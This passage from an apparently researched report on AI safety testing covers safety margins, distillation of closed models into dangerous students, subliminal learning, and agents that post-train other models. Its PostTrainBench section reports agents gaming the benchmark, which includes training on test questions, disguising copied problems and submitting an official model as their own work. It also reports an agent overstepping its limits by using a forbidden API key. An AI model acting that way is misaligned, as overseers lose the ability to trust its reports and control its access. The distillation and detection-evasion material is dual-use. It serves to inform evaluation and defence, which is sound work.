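Combining two enhancements with gains of 5 and 20 would give a gain of 100 only if the gains multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains on the same task fall well below the product, but they had too little data to check. In this example, the combined result could range from about 58, if the smaller enhancement added nothing, to 66. The model might or might not cross the threshold, so the testers have to test the two enhancements together.

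Test error can easily use up a margin of 2.4 points. If the score is the percentage of 200 questions answered correctly, its standard error is:

100 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points

The 95% range extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly 35 to 49. If the true score is 49, a 20-fold gain raises the score to about 65. Narrowing the range to 2.4 points on each side would take about 1,600 questions, and few tests of dangerous capability are that long.

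An error in the slope has a similar effect. If a tenfold rise in compute adds 14 points instead of 12, the 20-fold gain takes the model from 42 to 60.2. The estimate also depends on how the testers got the starting score. If they used a strong scaffold, the 42 already includes some of the 20-fold gain, and adding all of it would overstate the danger. If they used a bare prompt, the 42 includes none of it.

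### Fixed buffers, extrapolation and retesting

The simplest margin is a fixed buffer, where the developer acts as if the level of concern were lower than it is. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. An outsider can easily check a rule like this, but the size of the buffer may be arbitrary. In the invented example, a 10-point buffer would allow any score below 50. A model just under that limit would reach 60 with a gain of about 7, which is smaller than many of the 2023 estimates.

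Evaluators can try to set the margin by extrapolating from the rate of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better and larger pre-training multiplies effective compute by more than 10 each year, and that post-training enhancements bring the total to more than 30. A model that already exists doesn't benefit from new pre-training, so only the remaining factor of about 3 applies to it. In the example, a factor of 3 adds 5.7 points a year, so the model would reach 60 in a little over three years, which is a short time for weights that nobody can recall. The factor is a rough average over many kinds of task, and progress on the dangerous task may be faster.

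Retesting on a schedule allows a smaller margin, because the margin only has to last until the next test. At the same rate, six months would add about 2.9 points, plus an allowance for test error. But retesting protects people only if the developer can restrict the model after a bad result. The developer can't do that with open weights, so the original margin has to cover the whole period in which people will use the model.

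Anthropic used to have a retesting rule of this kind. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 required a new comprehensive assessment once a model had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in compute would bring, or once six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. In the invented example, a fourfold increase is worth 7.2 points, so the rule would have required a new test well before the model reached 60.

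Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, replaces the old chapter on capability assessment with one on Risk Reports, the company's periodic accounts of the dangers its models pose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the first version of the rewrite, says the reports were to appear every three to six months. He describes the policy's design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument", and concludes that the policy depends mainly on trust because the company can change the contents at any time. An argument can cover a new scaffold that a fixed multiple would miss, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

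On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause leaves more time to test new models, but people can still find better scaffolds for the models they already have.

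The EU's Code of Practice combines a margin with retesting. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the margin must allow for later improvements in capability, for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and for safeguards that people get around. Like the early draft of SB 1047, the Code doesn't set the size of the margin. But in a report to the EU's AI Office, developers must explain the margin they chose and list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

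Developers must also update the report when further post-training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can do. A developer that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless that model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as no riskier than a model already judged safe. The first exception does not necessarily cover every model whose weights have stayed the same, since outsiders' new tools can change what the model can do.

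### Where a straight line fails

Extrapolation assumes that the score will keep rising at about the same rate, which can be badly wrong for long tasks. Suppose an attack has ten steps, every step must succeed, and the model has the same chance at each one. With a 50% chance per step, it completes the attack about 0.1% of the time. At 80%, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Someone who measured only completed attacks would see almost no successes for a long while and predict little improvement, even though the model was getting better at each step.

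Enhancements can also start working suddenly. Davidson and colleagues observe that many become effective only once a model is large enough. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use their tools. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assesses misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and lists as one limitation of the assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

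A new tool can make a task possible for the first time, leaving no earlier scores to extrapolate from. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent built from several copies of GPT-4 and connected to robotic laboratory equipment. Given a single instruction to synthesise a drug such as ibuprofen, the agent could search for a method and write the code to operate the equipment. Tests of GPT-4 without the equipment would not have predicted how well the combination worked.

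Testers can get earlier warning by scoring each step of a long task separately, and by giving the model the correct result when it fails a step so they can still test it on the later ones. A person can stand in for a tool that doesn't exist yet or is too dangerous to connect. For example, if the model's next step is laboratory work, a technician can carry out a harmless equivalent and report the result.

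## Testing what another model gains from training on the model's outputs

Customers of a closed model can train their own model on its answers, a process called distillation. The closed model can therefore contribute to a dangerous one even if nobody alters it or steals its weights. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its outputs the student. The teacher's developer can refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't add safeguards to the student, monitor its use, or withdraw it. An attacker can start with an open-weight model that someone has already altered never to refuse, then train it on the teacher's answers to add the expertise it lacks.

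### How much of the gap the student closes

Researchers often report the result as performance gap recovered, the share of the difference between a weak and a strong model that the training closes:

performance gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the weak model's score before training, F is its score after training on the strong model's outputs, and S is the strong model's own score. If W is 0.8, S is 2.6 and F is 1.5, training closed 0.7 of the initial 1.8 gap between the two models, or 39%.

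The percentage depends on which strong model the testers use for comparison. If S were 4.6, the same student would have recovered only 18% of the gap, although it would be just as dangerous. When the gap is small, a slight change in F can also move the figure by tens of percentage points. Testers should therefore report all three scores and compare F directly with the level of concern.

### What harmless answers can teach

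*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, January 2026) measured this kind of transfer for chemical weapons. The researchers collected a closed model's answers to harmless questions in a related field. They removed material that seemed directly useful for weapons, so that any improvement would come from individually harmless answers, and fine-tuned open-weight models on the rest. They then tested the fine-tuned models on eight tasks about making and handling chemical weapons.

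With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and the smallest student, with 8 billion parameters, recovered 24.7%. Training the larger student for one pass through the 9.7 million tokens of data takes about 4×10^18 operations, which costs roughly $4 to $12 at the rates used earlier. The RAISE Act's former distillation clause would have applied at $5 million. The main difficulty in undoing a data filter was the scarcity of training data, but in this case the closed model generated the data.

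The team ran two controls. In one, they fine-tuned the open-weight models on the models' own answers. In the other, they fine-tuned them on 14 million tokens from chemistry textbooks. Both controls produced small gains or made the models worse, so neither the extra training nor the textbook knowledge explains the result. But the textbooks covered only high-school and undergraduate material, so they are a limited substitute for what an attacker could find on the internet.

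Each newer Anthropic or OpenAI model the team tried as a teacher produced a larger gain than the one before it. Training the same student on answers from Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the original gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The safety margin for an open-weight model should therefore allow for future teachers as well as future scaffolds.

More training examples also helped, but the student model stopped improving after 500 on some tasks and was still improving at 10,000 on others.

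The subject of the training data mattered a great deal. Among several harmless fields, training on the closest one closed 33.7% of the gap, while training on three more distant ones closed between 7% and 17%. Answers in all the fields had a similar length and format, so the student was not simply learning to write like the teacher. Defenders might therefore need to restrict only a narrow range of subjects, but a result in chemistry may not hold for other dangers. For example, OpenAI achieved little when it tried to improve gpt-oss with a stronger model's hacking solutions.

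Kaunismaa and colleagues also estimated how much the teacher's safeguards had helped. When they trained the student on openly harmful answers instead of harmless ones, it closed 50.9% of the gap. Restricting an attacker to harmless answers therefore cut the gain by about a third, and an attacker could recover more than that by waiting for a better teacher.

Stricter filtering did not prevent the gain. The team tested a version of Claude guarded by classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat them. The classifiers blocked almost all of the original questions, although these were harmless, but let through a different set of harmless questions. A student trained on the answers to that second set closed 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on answers from an unguarded model.

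### Grading answers that nobody can safely try out

These percentages depend on how the researchers graded the text, because they could not check answers about chemical weapons by following the instructions. They first used a keyword rubric, a list of technical terms that a good answer should contain. They took the terms from those that appeared often in answers by a version of Claude that does not refuse requests.

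This kind of rubric can give full marks to useless instructions, because an answer may contain every expected term and still put the steps in an impossible order or include one wrong value that ruins the procedure. The team therefore developed anchored comparison, in which another AI model compares an answer with reference answers on each of the task's main goals. The reference answers need not be correct, because they only provide a fixed point of comparison. Scores run from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

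| Check on the grading method | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% |
| Agreement with human experts on which of two answers was better | 75% | 88% |
| Score for expert-checked procedures from a journal | About 40% of keywords | 4.6 |
| Score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same harmless tasks | 82% of keywords | 2.6 |
| Score for Llama 3.3 70B on the same harmless tasks | About 40% of keywords | 0.8 |

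The rubric agreed with experts 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer. It also ranked the journal procedures about the same as Llama's answers and far below Claude's. The rubric's list came from Claude's answers, so it probably rewarded sounding like Claude, which a student model trained on Claude's outputs learns to do. On the rubric, Llama 3.3 70B appeared to recover 61.5% of the gap instead of 38.8%.

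Anchored comparison still missed about half of the planted errors. The experts checked only four of the eight tasks, and the team had to work around Claude's refusals to measure the strong model's score. If the workaround lowered that score, the true gap was wider and the students recovered a smaller share of it. The study is good evidence that the students' answers improved, but weaker evidence that anyone could carry them out in a laboratory.

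A tester who adapts the method should plant errors of known severity in good answers and report how many the grader catches. Experts should compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The team also controlled answer length, because both grading methods tended to favour longer answers.

### Measuring the transfer before release

Most tests of a closed model's safeguards send it harmful requests and judge one answer at a time. In this attack the closed model never receives a harmful request, so it can pass every such test and still produce outputs that are effective for training another model. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered attacks on the service and theft of the weights, but not this attack.

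To test what another model gains from a new model's outputs, a developer has to train a student model on them. The student should be the strongest open-weight model an attacker could use, with its refusals removed. The testers collect answers from the new model with its safeguards switched on, train the student on them, and give it dangerous tasks that were not in the training data. They should repeat this with several amounts of data, and again with answers from the best teacher model already available to an attacker.

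The following scores are invented, but they continue the earlier example, in which the student starts at 0.8.

| Outputs used for training | Student of the new model | Student of the existing model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The first thousand outputs add 0.3 points. The next four thousand add 0.1 points per thousand, and the last five thousand add 0.04. A single average would hide how quickly the student improves at first, and those early gains are the hardest for a developer to prevent. At 5,000 outputs the student has gained 0.7 points, but an attacker could have gained 0.4 of those by training on the existing model, so the new model contributes the remaining 0.3. That contribution will shrink as other good teachers appear, but the student will be no less dangerous.

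A student model can learn from more than another model's final answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that made Claude write out step-by-step reasoning for training data, and others that made it grade answers so that its scores could guide another model's reinforcement learning. Testers who train a student only on final answers may therefore underestimate how much it can gain from the model's outputs.

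### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

Several American developers say that rivals have already distilled their models on a very large scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Just Security reports that Google also documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

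In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

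The reported numbers then grew quickly. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It also said that seven Chinese labs had distilled Claude since February, and that Alibaba used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

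Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, outputs from a closed model helped make one of the strongest open-weight models.

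Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek had already released R1 early that year. The list may refer to later versions of V3, but the agencies do not say so.

The accused companies have said little in public about these claims. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February, according to *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt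 to hold back Chinese AI. Anthropic later named SenseTime as one of the seven labs. China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it sells a competing product and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms, but outsiders can't check most of this. The practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models.

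The counts, even if accurate, show how much text the companies collected, not how much their models gained from it. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber abilities "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". It attributes this to better general reasoning, which it says helps with almost any task. Kaunismaa and colleagues found much smaller gains from training on distant subjects, but they used older teacher models and thousands of exchanges rather than millions, so the findings could both be right. Anthropic gives no scores, so its claim needs an independent test that trains a student model on a large set of reasoning transcripts with the dangerous subjects removed.

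### Testing whether the company would notice

A developer can sometimes recognise distillation from the pattern of requests even when each request looks ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the government's advice, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. However, an operator with enough accounts can keep the traffic on each one low. The table shows average traffic per account, calculated from figures Anthropic published. The Moonshot figures come from The Next Web's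 *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and those for Zhipu (Z.AI) come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The last row is invented.

| Collection | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | Up to about 860 |
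| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | Under 6 |
| A small set for one dangerous skill | 5,000 | 50 | 10 days | 10 |

Moonshot's accounts each sent fewer requests per day than many ordinary users. Anthropic says the requests were also real questions from Moonshot's customers, which Moonshot forwarded to Claude before presenting the replies as its Kimi model's. A daily request limit on each account would not have caught this, so Anthropic has to connect the accounts with one another.

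The case in the invented row is even harder to detect. Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 examples for most of their experiments. At their peak rate, Alibaba's operators would have collected that many in under three minutes. Detection that works against a company copying a model's general abilities may therefore miss a small group that wants one dangerous skill.

To measure detection, a developer can have a team collect outputs through ordinary accounts and resellers without warning the staff who watch for abuse. The team records how many outputs it obtains before the developer restricts the accounts, and how many of the accounts the developer links to each other. The developer can then find the number of outputs on the curve from the student test. If the team obtains 20,000 outputs and the student stops improving at 10,000, detection comes too late to limit the student's improvement.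 The developer should also count how many legitimate heavy users its system flags.

Another defence is to make the outputs less useful for training. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, or sending suspected collectors to a weaker model without telling them. The developer can test this by training one student model on normal outputs and another on altered ones. It also has to check how the altered answers would affect a customer it wrongly suspected.

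A lab can still buy conversations that other people have had with the model. Anthropic says resellers often save their customers' exchanges without consent and sell them as training data. The developer sees only scattered, genuine use, so it should not assume in its risk assessment that detection will limit how much data an attacker can get.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on a model's outputs can also pass on traits that no reader would find in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. The team discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite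 animal, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than before the fine-tuning.

The effect depends largely on the teacher and student starting as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are patterns that change a model's behaviour when researchers add them to its internal activity. Giving the teacher a trait has much the same effect as adding such a pattern, and slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student built on the same model can predict those numbers better by adopting the pattern, and it acquires the trait as a result. Patterns from one model were less reliable at predicting an unrelated model's text in a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B.

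Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a pre-trained base. Ordinary distillation does not, since the students in the chemistry study came from different companies than their teacher. Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a concern when a developer trains a new version of a model on the outputs of an earlier version with the same base. It matters less for a rival with a different base or a successor trained from scratch.

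Later experiments confirmed the effect, but its strength varied. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested three small models and found the effect nearly absent in one. The effect was stronger for some traits than others, and it grew as the number of possible answers shrank. The researchers could not repeat the main original experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of the GPT-4.1 model that those experiments used.

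A trait can also change as it passes from the teacher model to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours across five models. Students often picked up preferences related to the teacher's, and a related preference often grew more in the student than the one the teacher had.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" determines how much it can learn. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

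The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. A tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt would have concluded that nothing had passed from the teacher to the student.

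These experiments used small models and harmless preferences, so they do not show that knowledge of weapons can pass through lists of numbers. If the LoRA finding holds for large models, developers who retrain all of a model's weights may face little risk from this effect. Nief and colleagues could not check whether the LoRA finding explains the results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

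A developer that trains a model on its predecessor's outputs still can't rely on reading or filtering the data. It should test the predecessor for unwanted traits before using its outputs, then test the new model for those traits and related ones. The tests should use both the system prompts from training and those customers will use. As a control, the developer can train a second copy in the same way on outputs from an unrelated model. A few such pairs are better than one, because Nief and colleagues found that the effect's strength varied a good deal between batches of data from the same teacher.

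If a trait appears, the developer may be able to remove its source without discarding the whole dataset. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that whether the student picks up a trait depends on the tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded those tokens from training, the student no longer picked up the trait.

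## Testing whether the model can modify other models by itself

Whoever distills or fine-tunes a model has to collect the data, set up the training, notice when it fails and check the result. A model that can do this work lets people without those skills modify other models. This risk falls under the first half of SB 1047's point (E), which covered using a model to make post-training modifications.

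### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether AI agents can do this engineering alone. The agent, a model running inside a scaffold, receives a base model that has been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. The agent also gets a benchmark to improve the model on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody answers its questions. The agent may use almost any data and any training method, but it may not train on the benchmark's test questions, alter the evaluation software or submit a different model.

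The test pairs each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 combinations. The benchmarks cover school maths, competition maths, graduate-level science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (turning a request in ordinary language into a correctly formatted command for software). Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each combination and the others once. Another AI agent then checked the code from each run for cheating. If it found any, the run received the untrained model's score.

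In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which solved none of 20 sample problems at the start. The agent searched the web for a coding dataset, wrote a training script and added a filter to keep out test problems. Its first training job, on 203,178 examples, was 38% complete when it timed out after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing configuration file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A final job on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and using Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

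Renting the chip costs up to $30 for each combination. Rank and colleagues put the fees for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 at $600 to $750 per run, apparently for all 28 combinations, so one modification costs about $50, including chip rental and model fees. A novice with a few hundred dollars could afford several attempts.

### What a score of 23.2% means

Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the official instruction-tuned versions, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, scored 51.1%. The agent therefore closed 36% of the gap:

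(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 36%

But base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt and dropped the chat formatting, the untrained models scored 18.1%. From that starting point, the agent closed only about 15% of the gap:

(23.2 − 18.1) / (51.1 − 18.1) ≈ 15%

The average weights each benchmark in inverse proportion to how much the official version improved on the base model. The 36% is therefore also the simple average of the share of the gap between those two models that the agent closed on each of the seven benchmarks.

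| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version | Share of gap closed from untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School maths | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
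| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

The science result is much less impressive than 61% suggests. Random guessing would score 25%, and the agent closed most of the gap by bringing the models up to that level. Function calling accounts for the agent's entire lead over the untrained models given examples. It adds 5.5 points to the weighted average, but the lead is only 5.1, so the trained models did slightly worse on the other six benchmarks combined.

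Even the function-calling gain may come largely from learning the format. In Rank and colleagues' test, the base Qwen3-4B scored 0% on function calling with examples in the prompt. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model with their own set-up, and it scored 64%, one point above the official version. The teams may have used different parts of the benchmark, but the base model evidently had much of the ability before any agent trained it.

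Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. An agent that can do only this kind of training may already be able to make the easiest harmful modification, removing a model's refusals, because that also changes how the model responds more than what it knows.

Agents did best against the official versions on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google was training a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve one skill, so the result doesn't show that agents are better engineers. It is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker may also want only one skill.

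The 89% score warrants some caution because the same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling test data. The public dataset had a section labelled "train" that contained the test questions, and the agent used it with three of the four base models. The 89% run presumably passed the cheating check, since a flagged run would have received the untrained model's score, but the check can miss cheating.

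Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of the function-calling score was about 18 points for Opus 4.6 and 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one attempt in five succeeds, an attacker who spends about $250 on five independent attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success. Testers should therefore report the best run as well as the average.

Testers should also try more than one scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode. A tester who used only OpenCode would have concluded that GPT-5.1 Codex Max could hardly improve a model. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, at 18.1% against 14.9%, and Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.3 Codex but not GPT-5.1 Codex Max, possibly because the extra text filled the model's context window.

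### Newer models and better-organised agents

Scores for Anthropic's models rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% within about six months. Part of that difference comes from comparing a smaller model with a larger one, but each line also gained about six points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, with Sonnet rising from 9.9% to 16.4% and Opus from 17.1% to 23.2%. OpenAI's scores did not rise between GPT-5.2 (21.4%) and the later GPT-5.4 (20.2%).

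In the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the best agent scored 27.9%. If the baselines did not change, it closed 47% of the gap measured from the untrained models and 30% of the gap measured from the models given examples.

These scores come from models that are no longer the newest. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores on a set of reasoning puzzles, has November 2026 entries for the newer GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. For a current comparison, testers can start with Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, which charts results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The published scores probably underestimate what the best agents can now do.

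Researchers have also raised scores without changing the model that does the engineering. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) gave agents ready-made workflows for preparing data, training, evaluating and recording results. Agents without this help made mistakes such as formatting training conversations incorrectly. When agents used the workflows, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%.

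*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the agent had a journal of its experiments, a library of training recipes and a second agent to diagnose each trained model. The agent completed more training runs in the same time, and the runs were shorter.

RSI-Master, published in September 2026, divides the work among several agents. Workers try different approaches in parallel, reviewers compare the evidence, and a main agent decides what to try next. According to Du and colleagues, a single agent often picks a training strategy early and spends the rest of its time on small adjustments. On one base model, RSI-Master averaged 54.5 and the next best system averaged 46.5.

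| Study | Set-up | Share of gap closed by the comparison agent | Share closed with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, all 28 combinations | 36% | 45% |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 28 combinations | 11% | 28% |
| *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* | Three benchmarks | 48.6% | 75.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Kimi K3, seven benchmarks, one base model | 48% | 69% |

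Only the two figures in the same row are comparable. For example, RSI-Master scored 54.5, below the 66.5 that the official version scored on the same measure. Its score cannot be compared with the 51.1% that the official versions scored in PostTrainBench, because RSI-Master had 12 hours instead of ten, could call on other AI models and used an unweighted average.

Ready-made workflows don't help every agent. When Du and colleagues ran AutoTrainess with Kimi K3, it scored 30.8, while Kimi K3 scored 43.7 in Claude Code, an ordinary coding scaffold. Du and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system and may not have found its best settings. But Yu and colleagues' own results also show that an incomplete set of workflows can be worse than none. On one base model, an agent scored 32.6% with all the workflows, 20.2% without the training workflow, and 26.7% with no workflows.

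Du and colleagues also used RSI-Master on a 35-billion-parameter model, with eight chips. The resulting model scored 41.2% on a set of 182 programming-contest problems, compared with 37.4% for the official version. The difference is seven problems and could be due to chance, but the experiment does show that the method is not confined to very small models.

### How agents cheated

When Rank and colleagues extended their tests to more agents, the cheating check found 23 cases of training on test data across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times. Other agents copied test questions into files labelled as synthetic data, or looked at which questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied coding problems, which made the copying harder to detect. After several failed attempts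 at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model as its own work.

One agent used an API key without permission. The evaluation software needed the key to access OpenAI's service, and Rank and colleagues forbade agents to use it for anything else. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction about two and a half hours into a run, but around hour seven, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the text available to the model, which is a risk in any long task.

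They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no violations, so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

The penalty for cheating can make an agent look less capable than it is. Opus 4.6 had 12 violations in 84 runs, eight of them in its 12 coding runs. If each violation was in a separate run, two-thirds of its coding runs were scored as no improvement. Its coding score is therefore a poor guide to how well it can train a model to code. Testers should report the share of runs with violations separately from the average score of the clean runs, and repeat the task until they have enough clean runs to judge the agent's ability.

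Du and colleagues checked every experiment that agents submitted, not just the final model. With the same model, Kimi K3, agents broke the rules in 8.2% of experiments run in Claude Code and 32.9% of those run in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Limiting agents to a fixed set of recorded operations cut the rates to 4.7% in Claude Code and 10.5% in Codex. RSI-Master, which has the same limits, had a rate of 0.0%. An AI auditor looked for violations and human experts rechecked the ones it found, so the experts may not have caught violations that the auditor missed.

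Some of these violations would be useful to an attacker. In one run, a system called Kimi Agent Swarm mixed 20% of the official version's weights into the model it was training. PostTrainBench forbids this because it is meant to measure training skill, but an attacker cares only about the finished model. Tests for dangerous modification should allow agents to start from official versions, merge models and train on other models' outputs. The tests should still forbid training on the test questions and altering the scoring, which raise the score without making the model more useful.

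Testers should count the unauthorised use of credentials separately, because it is harmful even when it doesn't affect the score. They can prevent much of the other cheating by keeping the final questions and scoring software on a machine the agent can't reach. They should also set a low spending limit on any key they give the agent and log every use of it.

### From general skill to a dangerous modification

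The agent's task in PostTrainBench is harder than an attacker's in one respect, because the agent has to start from a base model. An attacker can download the official post-trained version, so the gap between 23.2% and 51.1% doesn't matter to them. The attacker's task is harder in other respects, because data on weapons is scarcer than data on school maths and the attacker would probably need to modify a much larger model.

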